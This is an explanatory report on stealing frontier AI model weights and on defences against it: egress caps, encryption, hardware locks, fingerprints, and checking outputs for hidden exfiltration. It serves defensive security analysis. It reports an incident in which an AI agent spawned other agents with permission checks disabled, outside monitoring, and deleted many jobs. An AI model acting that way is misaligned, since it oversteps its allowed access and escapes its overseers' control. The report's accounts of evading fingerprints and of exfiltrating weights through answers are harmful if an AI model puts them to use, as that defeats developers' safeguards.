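# Why stolen AI model weights suit a quick theft that accepts detection

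## What model weights are, and two ways to spy on an AI developer

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learned in training, saved as files. They encode the model's abilities, and anyone with a complete copy and suitable computers can run it. Weight theft means copying those files without the developer's consent. Developers have always had commercial reasons to prevent it, and as models become more capable, governments have begun to treat it as a matter of national security. A spy inside a computer network usually tries to stay hidden for as long as possible, but someone who wants only the weights might do better to take them quickly and accept that the developer will notice.

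### Training, weights and inference

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a very long calculation. It takes in text as numbers, combines those numbers with the weights, and predicts the next token. (A token is a word or a piece of one; four tokens make about three words.) The architecture is the fixed order of operations in the calculation. At the start of training, the weights are roughly random and the predictions are useless. The developer then runs huge amounts of text through the model. After each batch, software measures how far the predictions were from the text that actually followed and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. When training ends, the developer freezes the weights. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. Running the finished model to get answers is called inference.

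Training costs far more than inference. RAND (2024), a US research organisation that studied how to protect weights, estimated that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took the equivalent of thousands of years of work by a single graphics processor. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Developers have since replaced both models, so the figures are useful mainly for their proportions. RAND put the cost of inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, GPT-4's training bill would pay for at least 15 trillion tokens, or more than 11 trillion words.

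The training data (rumoured to exceed ten terabytes for GPT-4) and years of research into better training methods also shape the final weights. Rebuilding the model without the weights would require assembling the computing power, data and research again. According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only enough computing power for inference and the model's architecture, which takes little space to describe and which the thief might be able to infer from the structure of the weights.

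The stolen files contain no training code and none of the developer's algorithmic insights, meaning the techniques and know-how that went into training. Their absence hampers the thief little on the first day, but possibly a lot later.

The size of the files helps the developer. An engineer can memorise an architecture but not two terabytes of weights, and a defender can notice that much data being moved. RAND considers weights easier to protect than architecture partly for this reason. Few employees need to read the complete files, since most work can go through software that passes questions to the model and returns its answers. But a commercial model has to be available online to its customers at all hours, which limits how thoroughly its owner can isolate it.

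Some of the most valuable weights belong to models that customers can't use. In August 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, disclosed that its staff were heavily using an unreleased "Model 2" for coding, agentic work and data generation. It had no plans to release the model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Outsiders can't buy access to such a model, so a foreign intelligence service that wanted to use it would need the weights or a way into Anthropic's own systems.

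### A stream of information and a single copy

Spies who target computer networks usually work through persistent access, a hidden presence that yields information only while it lasts. Inside an AI developer, it might yield new research notes, training code and experimental results every week. RAND notes that most of the advanced, patient intrusions that states run go on for years before anyone finds them. A spy who is discovered keeps what they have already read but gets nothing new. If they were counting on several more years of material, they lose most of the operation's value.

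A minor incident at Anthropic had the same structure, although it involved contractors rather than spies. A few workers at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, which lets software send requests to a model. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, then one of the company's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. After an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. Because nobody had taken any weights, the contractors could no longer use Mythos Preview.

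Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, also depends on access. The copier needs a steady flow of answers from the other model, and the developer can close the accounts that supply them (though the copier may open new ones). Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes illicit distillation among other abuses. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), Anthropic accuses Chinese labs including Moonshot and DeepSeek of copying its models. The accusation concerns copying through answers, not stealing weights.

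A thief who steals the weights copies the files once and then runs the model on their own machines. The developer's monitoring, account bans and filters against dangerous requests work only on the developer's systems, so they don't affect the copy. Closing the security hole the thief used doesn't affect it either.

A thief can copy model weights in two ways. A quick copy is a single fast theft by someone who expects to be discovered and lose access. Quiet copying is slower and covert, so that the thief can keep access and take later models too. It therefore combines the two kinds of spying, stealing files and maintaining access.

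### Interruption and discovery

"Detection" here covers two events with very different consequences. The victim may notice the transfer and stop it before the copy is complete, which is an interruption, or learn of the theft after the copy is complete, which is a discovery.

Suppose a thief's transfer of a model's files runs from Monday to Wednesday. If the developer notices on Tuesday and cuts the connection, it has interrupted the theft, and the thief has only some of the files. If the developer notices on Thursday, or a year later, it has discovered the theft, but the thief has the whole model. The thief also gets the whole model if someone notices on Tuesday but nobody manages to stop the transfer before it finishes. Noticing the transfer early therefore helps only if somebody can stop it in time.

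A spy who relies on persistent access is always at risk, because discovery at any time ends the collection and loses whatever they would have gathered afterwards. Someone stealing model weights risks losing them only during the hours or days before the copy is complete. Later discovery may still hurt the thief, through retaliation for example, but it does not take the copy away.

This is why the claim that a weight thief "doesn't care about getting caught" is too loose to assess. The thief might not care about being discovered, but plainly does care about being interrupted, because that means getting into trouble without getting the model.

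### How well the leading developers can defend themselves

The chance of preventing or interrupting a theft depends on who is attacking. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted attacks into five operational capacities by the attackers' resources and skills. It then defined five matching security levels. A system at a given level can likely stop attacks of the corresponding capacity or lower.

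| Capacity and level | Operations that a system at this level can likely stop | Examples of attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted mass attacks |
| 2 | Professional but opportunistic attacks of moderate effort | Individual professional hackers; capable groups pursuing a low priority |
| 3 | Operations by cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Major criminal groups; industrial spies; disgruntled employees |
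| 4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups; many intelligence agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The strongest states, on rare occasions |

The capacities describe operations, not actors, so one country can appear in two rows. RAND estimates that the top cyber nations can each run more than 100 capacity 4 operations a year but seldom mount one of capacity 5. Whether an attacker would use such a rare, top-priority operation on a particular developer's weights depends on its priorities, but that choice becomes easier to imagine as the models improve.

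On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that security reviews had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has examined how the two developers protect themselves, said on the record that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". If that is right, the two companies can keep out most criminals but cannot count on keeping out a state.

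Anthropic disputed the assessments, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. Reuters could not independently verify the newspaper's report. Anthropic's objection has some force, because many of the measures on RAND's lists, such as who may access the weights and through what software, are hard to see from outside. RAND itself warned in 2024 that judging which real systems meet its levels is difficult and even controversial, and that the lists are not a compliance regime. But a verdict around level 3 is better supported than a higher one would be, because RAND's experts agreed much more closely about what attackers of capacities 1 to 3 can do than about capacities 4 and 5.

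Anthropic had already conceded most of the point about state attackers, though. It publishes periodic risk reports under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety rules. The latest of these reports appeared on 14 August 2026 and covers events up to 15 July, according to thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*. By Faisal's account, Anthropic judged in this report that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It treated sophisticated insiders as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, along with state hackers who chain together novel zero-days (software flaws that the vendor does not yet know about). Anthropic added that no frontier developer, meaning one whose models are among the most capable of their time, met the bar, and that it was investing heavily to get there. Mehta (2026) describes the same admission in *OpenAI, Anthropic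 Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*.

Part of the exclusion is more than a year older than the August report. Anthropic (2026) records in its policy's change log that it amended a footnote to its "ASL-3" security standard in May 2025. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but the amended version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. ASL-3 belongs to Anthropic's own scale and is easy to confuse with RAND's level 3, which does cover insiders. The reviewers reportedly rated Anthropic a little short of RAND's level 3, which is plausible for a company whose standard excludes sophisticated insiders. The public evidence for OpenAI is thinner, consisting of the newspaper's two unnamed sources and Rosen.

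Rosen's remedies for closing the gap, as Mehta reports them, include isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and restricting what employees can access, all of which could slow work on new models. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the labs could do a lot more and should have to. Developers are already recruiting former intelligence staff, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), and OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA.

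All of this concerns vulnerability rather than actual theft, and neither Faisal nor Mehta mentions a case in which a state has taken a leading developer's weights. Other kinds of break-in do happen. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) reports that people used Claude to break into ChatGPT in September 2026 as part of a bug-hunting programme. According to RAND, the weights of at least one leading model of its day, and arguably two, have also leaked. The lack of a reported state theft is only weak reassurance, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A developer might also discover a theft and keep quiet about it, or never discover it.

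This report tests the claim that stealth matters less to a thief who copies the weights than to a spy who relies on persistent access, because the thief still has the copy after the theft is discovered. But the copy becomes outdated as developers release better models, and a thief who wants those too still has reason to avoid detection.

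## Why a completed copy cannot be revoked

If a thief has a complete, usable copy of a model, the developer cannot take it back or switch it off after discovering the theft. Most other things that spies and criminals steal lose some or all of their value once the victim finds out.

### What a thief needs to run the model

The RAND study lists two things a thief needs besides the files: the architecture and computing power for inference. Sella Nevo, who directs the RAND centre behind the study, adds some knowledge of machine learning. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Nevo describes all three as "fairly small potatoes" next to the cost of producing the weights.

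The files reveal much of the model's architecture, because the number and dimensions of the tables of weights show how many layers the model has and how wide each one is. Some settings may not appear in the files, and Nevo cautions that a thief can't always infer the whole design. But a thief can test a guess by running the model, since a wrong design usually produces gibberish. Banerjee points out in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that anyone who got far enough into a developer's network to copy the weights has probably taken many of its technical secrets too.

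The hardware a thief needs depends mainly on the model's size, because the processors' memory has to hold the weights. The largest version of LLaMA, which Meta developed in 2023, has 65 billion weights. The *LLaMA 1 65B GGUF* page on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, lists it at 121 gigabytes in its original form and about 65 gigabytes in a compressed form that loses very little quality. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes per weight, would need at least 25 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

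A state or a large company could easily afford that. Running thousands of copies at once, or selling answers to the public, would take far more. Banerjee doubts that a country like Russia could compete with OpenAI on price, because it lacks the processors and the economies of scale. So a shortage of hardware limits how much work the thief can do with the model, but a small cluster would be enough for a single team of researchers or hackers.

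### Why the developer's controls stop working

Monitoring, account bans and filters run on the developer's servers, so they don't apply to a stolen copy running elsewhere. Refusals do come with the files, because developers train their models to turn down dangerous requests and that training changes the weights. The stolen model will at first refuse the same requests, but the thief can fine-tune it, which means briefly continuing the training on examples of their own choosing. Fine-tuning costs very little compared with the original training, and Nevo says it is known to remove such guardrails.

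The developer also loses the chance to correct its mistakes. If it finds that one of its models gives real help with building weapons, it can retrain or withdraw the version that it serves to customers. The stolen copy stays as it was on the day of the theft. (The thief gets none of the developer's later improvements either.)

### What a victim can undo

A stolen password works only while the server accepts it, and the server's owner can change the password at any time. Much other stolen digital property also works only while someone else's system accepts it.

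| What the thief took | What the victim can do on discovery | What the thief still has |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden access to a network | Cut it off, after finding every way in | Whatever they have already copied |
| Passwords and keys | Replace them | Strings of characters that open nothing |
| Knowledge of a software flaw | Patch the flaw | A way into systems whose owners have not updated |
| Personal records | Nothing, beyond warning the people concerned | The records |
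| Model weights | Nothing, if the copy is complete and usable | A working model |

Victims seldom carry out these repairs perfectly. For example, RAND notes that the operators of the SamSam ransomware relied on flaws from 2010 to 2012 to attack computers that still lacked the updates in 2015 to 2018. A patch also does not remove an intruder who is already inside. In 2021, hackers whom the White House linked to China's Ministry of State Security used flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email servers to install tools for remote access. The hackers could keep operating after the owners patched the flaws, according to *Cybersecurity* (2022) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US agencies for Congress. Still, each of these victims could reduce what the thief would gain in future.

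Personal records are the closest match to weights, since a hospital can't take back its patients' dates of birth once a thief has them. But a criminal usually has to get those records past a bank or a government office to commit fraud, and these can add further checks, whereas a thief can use a stolen model without anyone's approval.

### How discovery ended the SolarWinds operation

Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service broke into SolarWinds and hid malicious code in updates to Orion, the company's network-monitoring program. Nearly 18,000 customers received the tampered updates, and the intruders picked out more than 200 high-value targets among them, by Nevo's count. The victims included Microsoft, the Pentagon and the US Treasury. The intruders directed each of these intrusions manually, copying emails and documents and looking for ways further into each network.

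Nevo puts the intruders' undetected access at about 14 months. That fits the dates in GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response* (2021), which run from the first breach of SolarWinds in September 2019 to November 2020, when the security firm FireEye noticed an intrusion into its own systems. The intruders had less than ten months to enter customers' networks through tampered Orion updates, which reached customers only after the intruders began inserting malicious code into Orion on 20 February 2020, by SolarWinds' own account. GAO's 2022 report dates the first breach to January 2019, which would mean the intruders spent nearly two years inside SolarWinds itself.

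Defenders shut down the code within weeks of FireEye finding it. The code regularly contacted an internet domain for instructions, so FireEye, Microsoft and the domain's registrar took over the domain and made it return a reply that caused the code to terminate itself (KrebsOnSecurity, 2020). This "killswitch" did not remove the Russians from every network. FireEye warned that they had quickly set up other ways into the networks it had examined, and the victims had to hunt those down separately. The spies kept everything they had copied, which Nevo believes was a lot, but they lost the route that had brought them new material.

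The killswitch worked because the malicious code depended on an outside computer, and the defenders could change that computer's reply. A file of weights contains no instruction to contact another computer. A developer could try to build such a dependence into its model before a theft, and researchers are working on ways to do this.

### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

RAND counts one, arguably two, irreversible leaks of leading models, referring to Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French developer Mistral. People with authorised access seem to have leaked both, and no state is known to have stolen either. But the cases still show what happens to weights after they leak.

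On 24 February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. A week later, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, someone posted a link to the whole package on the forum 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, which lets people download pieces of a file from one another's computers, so Meta had no central server to shut down. CyberScoop reported soon afterwards that the model was easily available through various such links. Users also put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta responded with takedown requests.

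In one such request, which is public, Meta (2023) asked the code-sharing site GitHub on 20 March to remove a repository that helped people download LLaMA. Meta alleged that most of the repositories copied from it also infringed Meta's rights, and GitHub acted against the whole network of 403. GitHub's action applied only to its own site and had no effect on anyone who already had the weights.

In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (U.S. Senate, 2023) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the leak. They complained that anyone in the world could now get the model "without monitoring or oversight". They asked how Meta was tracking the copies and what takedown notices it had sent, but not whether it could get the model back. They wrote that after release, models like LLaMA "will always be available to bad actors".

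Copies stayed in circulation. Hugging Face's *llama-65b* page recorded 1,972 downloads of the largest model in a single month. The third party who set up the page asks people to use the files only if Meta has granted them access. The compressed copy on Hugging Face mentioned earlier uses a file format that dates from August 2023, so people were still repackaging the weights months after Meta's notices. By then Meta had less reason to pursue the copies, because in July 2023 it had released a better successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download. The best evidence that takedowns fail therefore comes from the first weeks, when the model spread despite Meta's efforts to stop it.

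Mistral made little effort to have its leaked model taken down. On or about 28 January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev uploaded an unfamiliar model to Hugging Face, and on one test it came close to GPT-4, the leading model of the day. Within days, Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. Mensch described it as a quantised (compressed) and watermarked version of an old model. He commented on the page that the poster "might consider attribution" rather than demanding the model's removal.

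Hugging Face's *miqu-1-70b* page still listed the files twelve months after the upload, with Mensch's suggested edit in place. Meanwhile, one user had published an uncompressed version within days, and somebody had merged the leaked model with another to make a larger one. Hugging Face's *miquliz 120b GGUF* page offers that larger model with a warning that it comes from a leaked asset and has no licence. Mistral's watermark didn't stop anyone from running the leaked model, though it may have helped the company recognise it (Mensch did not say so).

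A state that stole weights would probably keep them to itself, so the victim would have no website it could ask to remove them and might not know where the files were. A few private copies are easier to destroy than thousands of public ones, and a government could in principle sabotage the thief's computers. But it would have to reach every copy, and the thief can keep a spare on a disconnected drive for very little money.

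### Encrypted files without the key

If a developer encrypts the weights before a theft, a thief who copies all the files but not the key can't run the model. Encryption scrambles the files so that only someone with the key, a long secret number, can restore them.

If the thief copied only encrypted weights, discovering the theft can still help the developer after the transfer has finished. The developer can encrypt its own copy under a new key and destroy the old one, and then nobody can open the stolen files. Switching to a new key without destroying the old one is not enough, because the thief might steal the old key later. This does not work if the thief already has the key or has already decrypted the files. Encryption can therefore allow revocation, but only if the developer set it up before the theft and protected the key better than the weights.

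Weights are hard to keep encrypted while a model is in constant use. Processors need the decrypted weights to run the model, so on an ordinary server a readable copy stays in memory for as long as the model is answering questions. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this exposure by having the processor decrypt the weights only inside a sealed-off area that even the machine's administrators can't read.

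RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step for protecting weights. In mid-2024 RAND called it "nascent and not production-ready", though feasible in the near term. In January 2026, Brown, Rivera and colleagues noted in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that some Nvidia processors have a related protection, which verifies that they run only authorised software, but that not every inference server has such features. RAND lists confidential computing among the measures for its level 4. Security reviewers reportedly put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 in December 2026, so it would be rash to assume that either company has it fully in place.

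### Weights tied to hardware or to permission

Another approach leaves the weights readable but makes them work badly on unauthorised hardware. In *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, Clifford and Saravanan (2024) tried two kinds of lock. One makes the model incompatible with quantisation, the compression that lets people run large models on cheaper hardware. The other ties the model's operation to a particular processor's traits, such as the number of clock cycles it takes to do arithmetic. The locks slowed the model very little on authorised hardware and significantly restricted its use elsewhere.

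Clifford and Saravanan aim only to make unauthorised use "inconvenient", and they accept that a thief could get round a lock with the right hardware or a major adjustment to the model. That might be enough to deter a small company with a leaked file, but a state that has stolen a leading model has engineers who can spend months adjusting it. Their work showed that such locks are feasible, but it did not produce one that a developer could rely on.

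In *OML*, Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024) aim to create weights that anyone may hold but that give good answers only when each question comes with a permission code from the owner. The owner could then disable a stolen copy by refusing to issue codes.

A check placed in front of the model does not work, because anyone who has the files can find it and delete it. The check has to be built into the model's calculations so that removing it ruins the model. Cheng and colleagues prove that such a scheme exists if one can apply indistinguishability obfuscation, a very strong way of hiding how a program works, to models of this kind. Nobody can yet do that for anything as large as a language model.

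They also prove that no scheme is perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised answers, who could use those answers to reconstruct what the model does. This matters less for weight theft, since the owner would presumably not give the thief any authorised answers.

The version Cheng and colleagues built falls well short of the ideal. It puts identifying marks in the model and relies on financial penalties for people who break the rules. Such penalties can restrain a customer who has signed an agreement and has money at stake, but not a foreign intelligence service. Cheng and colleagues expected the full idea to take years of sustained research. Their text discusses DeepSeek's R1 model, so that judgement dates from 2025 at the earliest.

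### Watermarks and planted triggers

Developers can also mark a model so that they can later prove where a copy came from, but a marked copy runs just as well as an unmarked one.

Brown and colleagues tested a watermark in a model's weights. They made very small changes to randomly chosen weights in one layer to encode a 128-bit message recording the time and origin of a copy, such as the data centre that held it. This took a tenth of a second, and they could still recover the whole message after fine-tuning the model on 1.2 million tokens of text. A developer that found a stolen model in circulation could use the message to work out when and where the theft happened, fix the weakness and take legal action. But the developer would need the weights to read the message, and Brown and colleagues did not test whether the watermark survives deliberate attempts to remove it.

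A developer can train a model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase, then type that phrase into any suspicious service. This test doesn't require the suspect model's files. Banerjee suggests it as a way to catch a thief who publishes the weights or sells access to them. Researchers have developed more elaborate versions, usually called fingerprints. *CTCC* (2025) describes one that the owner checks using only the suspect model's answers to questions. *EverTracer* (2025) also uses the probabilities that the model assigns to its words. All these tests require the owner to be able to question the model, so they can't catch a thief who runs it on a closed network.

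Some fingerprints don't even survive ordinary use. In experiments in *KinGuard* (2026), fine-tuning on public datasets of up to 52,000 examples completely erased one earlier kind of fingerprint and made another unreliable. Merging the marked model with a second model quickly wiped out both. *KinGuard* proposes planting a body of knowledge instead of a phrase and a set response, and this method held up better.

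However, a thief who knows about fingerprints can do more than fine-tune and merge. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) criticised most existing tests for covering only such harmless changes. Their own attacks defeated identification in all ten recent fingerprinting schemes they targeted, while keeping the model useful. The robustness tests in *KinGuard*, published a few months later, are mainly of the kind they had criticised, so its better results are weak evidence that its fingerprints would survive a determined thief.

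Marks may still affect what a thief does with the model. Banerjee thinks a state would probably not publish stolen weights, because public knowledge of the theft would harm it diplomatically, and a reliable mark makes the theft more likely to come out. But a state that wanted the model for its own research or intelligence work could still use it in private.

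## Why detection still matters until the copy is complete

A developer can interrupt the theft of a model until the thief has copied all of it, and a partial copy may be worth very little. Once the copy is complete, the developer can't undo the theft. So a developer that can't prevent a break-in can still try to make copying take longer than detection.

### What part of a model is worth

Half of a model is worth much less to a thief than half of a company's research notes, which have roughly half the value of the full set, or more if the thief took the best ones first. A language model runs its calculation through dozens of layers, each of which needs the results of the one before. A thief who has only the first half of the layers gets intermediate numbers instead of answers. If the missing weights are scattered across all the layers, every step of the calculation comes out wrong.

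In their analysis of weight theft, Brown and colleagues assume that a partial copy is far less valuable than a full one, and they count an attempt as a failure if the defender detects it before the last piece has left. They did not measure the value of partial copies. The assumption is safe for a copy that is half complete but less safe for one that is 98% complete, since a thief with money and processors could try to retrain the missing part. The value of a copy probably stays low for most of the transfer and then climbs steeply near the end. Treating anything short of a full copy as worthless is reasonable for rough arithmetic.

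### The timing condition

Whether a quick copy works depends on three lengths of time. The transfer time is the size of the files divided by the rate at which they leave. The time to notice runs from the start of the transfer until a person or an automatic system recognises it. The time to stop runs from then until the data actually stops flowing. A quick copy succeeds if

transfer time < time to notice + time to stop

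A model with a trillion weights fills 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, so copying it over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second takes about 27 minutes. If an alarm goes off after ten minutes and the staff on duty need another 20 minutes to work out what it means and cut the connection, the thief finishes with about three minutes to spare. If software cuts the connection within one minute of the alarm, the thief gets about 40% of the files.

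In both the contractor incident at Anthropic and the SolarWinds operation, defenders took far longer to notice the activity than to stop it. But the SolarWinds intruders moved fairly little data at a time, and terabytes leaving a server that normally sends short answers should be much easier to spot.

But a developer can notice only what it monitors. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an incident in which an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and the company's automated monitoring covered none of this activity. Staff discovered the agents because one of them had deleted a large number of jobs. This was not a theft, and measuring outgoing traffic is different from monitoring what agents do. Still, a leading developer learned by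 accident what was happening on some of its most sensitive machines, so a developer might not always notice a theft quickly.

Disconnecting a server that is answering paying customers loses money, and whoever ordered it will have to justify the decision if the alarm was false. A developer might reasonably want a person to confirm an alarm before disconnecting the server, but a 27-minute transfer leaves little time for that. Slowing the transfer would allow more time.

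### A cap on outgoing data

The developer can cap how fast data leaves the computers that hold the weights. The cap sets a minimum transfer time, whether or not anyone has noticed the thief.

| Rate at which data can leave | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Share copied after one day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | All |
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | All |
| 1 terabyte a day | 2 days | 50% |
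| 100 gigabytes a day | 20 days | 5% |
| 20 gigabytes a day | 100 days | 1% |

With transfers capped at 20 gigabytes a day, the thief would have less than a quarter of the model even if the developer took three weeks to notice the transfer and two more days to stop it.

Ryan Greenblatt set out the idea of upload limits in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024). He argued that they are relatively simple to enforce, which matters because a defence against a competent attacker has to keep working after much else has failed. Roy Rinberg, in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026), gives the example of a processor whose only link to the outside can carry 100 gigabytes a day. Even an attacker with full control of that processor can't get more than that out in a day, as long as they don't also control the equipment that enforces the limit.

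Rinberg also describes a quick copy as an exception to the usual rule that stealing more data raises the risk of getting caught. If a thief can take the entire model in one operation, he writes, "it doesn't matter if they're caught", because the weights are gone before the defenders can respond. A tight enough cap on outgoing data removes that exception, because a thief who needs 100 days to copy the weights has to stay hidden for 100 days, like a spy who relies on persistent access.

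Until the copy is complete, the thief is in one respect worse off than the spy. If the developer finds each of them on day 90, the spy can still use all 90 days of documents, while the thief has 90% of a model, which may not work at all. The thief does not yet benefit from the theft being irrevocable, because there is no complete copy to keep.

A developer can't set the cap on outgoing data below the amount that customers need to receive. Rinberg guesses that OpenAI sends out about a terabyte of text a day and that a leading model also takes up about a terabyte, so a cap by itself would delay a thief by about one day. Someone replying to his post put both numbers at between 1 and 10 terabytes, counting the text separately for each data centre, which gives a roughly similar ratio. Greenblatt predicted in 2024 that over its lifetime a company's most powerful model would probably send out no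 more than a few orders of magnitude more data than its own size. If it sent out 100 times its size over a year of service, a cap set at its average traffic would delay a thief by less than four days.

One day is much longer than 27 minutes, and the defender may have even more time than that. A thief who used the whole allowance would leave no capacity for sending answers to customers, and the developer would notice if the service failed for a whole day. How much a thief could take without being noticed depends on how much spare capacity the developer keeps for busy periods.

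The developer can also compress its legitimate traffic and then lower the cap. Rinberg estimates that existing text compression methods would extend the copying time from one day to between five and ten. Having the model reword its answers as briefly as possible might extend it to 20 days. An experimental scheme could in principle reach 250 days, but it works on only some questions, and he says it isn't ready for use. These are rough figures from text that resembles public chat logs or test questions in mathematics and coding, so they would differ for a developer whose customers mostly ask for something else.

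Unreleased models should be easier to protect in this way. Anthropic's "Model 2" has no outside customers, so its answers never need to leave the company. However, staff who use it heavily for coding still need a good connection to it wherever they work.

Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025) adapts RAND's levels into a strict standard. A developer meets a given level for its weights if it has a 95% chance of defeating the corresponding kind of attacker over an attempt lasting up to two months. To hold out that long with only a cap on outgoing data, a developer with a 2-terabyte model would have to send less than about 33 gigabytes a day, a thirtieth of what Rinberg thinks OpenAI sends to its customers. Dean treats restricting the fast connections out of data centres as the main obstacle to reaching level 3 for weights.

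A cap does not protect algorithmic insights. Dean estimates that a thief could steal an important part of a month's research secrets in about a kilobyte of text, which is two billion times less data than the weights.

Finally, compression can shrink the weight files themselves, as Brown and colleagues warn, and this weakens any cap.

### Anthropic's limits since 2025

Anthropic announced a cap of this kind on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 standard. The accompanying report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), lists "egress bandwidth controls", or limits on the rate of outgoing data, first among its main new security measures. Anthropic describes most of the measures as established good practice but calls this one "more unique, experimental" and its first version "preliminary".

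According to the report, the controls are meant to slow any transfer, so that the size of the weights works in the developer's favour, and to make a large transfer stand out sooner, so that security systems can block it before the copy is complete. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time that even an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems would find it very difficult to get the weights out before being detected. It also reported a side benefit, which was that setting the limits required staff to find out what data was leaving the company's internal systems and why.

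That was a goal for the future, and outsiders cannot easily tell how far Anthropic has got. The company's February 2026 risk report still lists the controls and says they make theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect, but it gives no figure for the limit. According to rud.is, the next risk report, out by August 2026, listed the controls as one of ten, and Anthropic had blacked out caveats on six of the ten without indicating which six. A developer has a good reason to keep such details from thieves, but without them nobody outside Anthropic can put its real cap into the table above.

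The August report also explains why the job is getting harder. Anthropic keeps adding computing power from different providers, and some have less mature security than others. A cap at one site does not help if the same weights are also stored at another site with a faster, less closely watched connection.

A network with no outside connection would be the strictest form of the cap. Anthropic said in 2025 that it might eventually have to keep weights on such isolated networks. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reported that early discussions had left the company sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By 19 October it had built prototype environments to find out how much they would reduce productivity, and it planned to deploy inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future". A commercial service has to let questions in and answers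 out, so these environments presumably keep some narrow, controlled connection.

### Checking the answers that leave

Any cap on the data leaving a commercial service has to leave room for answers. A thief who controls the server that writes the answers might hide pieces of the weights in them, and a cap doesn't distinguish these from ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a check designed to detect this. One of the researchers works at Anthropic.

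The check relies on how a language model picks each token. The model calculates a probability for every possible token, and the software draws one at random. Computers usually produce random numbers from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed gives the same draws. So if a second computer has the model, the question and the seed, it can work out which token the server should have drawn at each point.

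Rinberg and colleagues propose checking answers on a separate server, with its own hardware and software, isolated from the machines that serve customers. The server compares each token of a finished answer with the one the honest model would have drawn. The two can differ even without tampering, because processors round numbers in slightly different ways and a tiny difference can change a close draw. The researchers measured how much honest runs vary and used this to score how plausibly an honest run could have produced each token. Tokens that score too badly raise an alarm. A thief who wants to avoid alarms can therefore use only the small variation that honest rounding would explain, and Rinberg and colleagues prove upper limits on how much information it could carry.

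Checking an answer takes less compute than writing it. The second server already has the whole answer and can process it in one go, which is typically three to ten times faster than writing text one token at a time.

The method was tested on four openly available models with between 3 and 30 billion weights. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, it cut the information a thief could extract through the model's answers to less than 0.5% of what they could otherwise carry, slowing the theft by a factor of more than 200. For a 1-terabyte model on a service that sends out about a terabyte a day, the theft would take an estimated 200 days or more instead of about one.

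The 200-day figure assumes that a result from a model with 30 billion weights also holds for one many times larger. The study also gives two false alarm rates, less than 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in the list of contributions. If the rate applies to each token, a billion legitimate tokens would set off up to ten million alarms at the first rate and 100,000 at the second. Either way, a developer would have to look for patterns among the alarms instead of investigating each one. The study also states that the method doesn't help if the model reveals its own weights as part of its intended behaviour.

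The 200 days apply only to a thief who keeps below the level that raises alarms. Rinberg and colleagues write that any detection scheme makes the thief choose between getting caught, with whatever follows from that, and leaking too slowly to be detected. A thief who accepts getting caught can ignore the alarms and send data as fast as the cap allows, finishing in about a day. The check shortens the time it takes to notice the theft, perhaps to minutes, but it protects against this thief only if the developer stops the transfer within that day.

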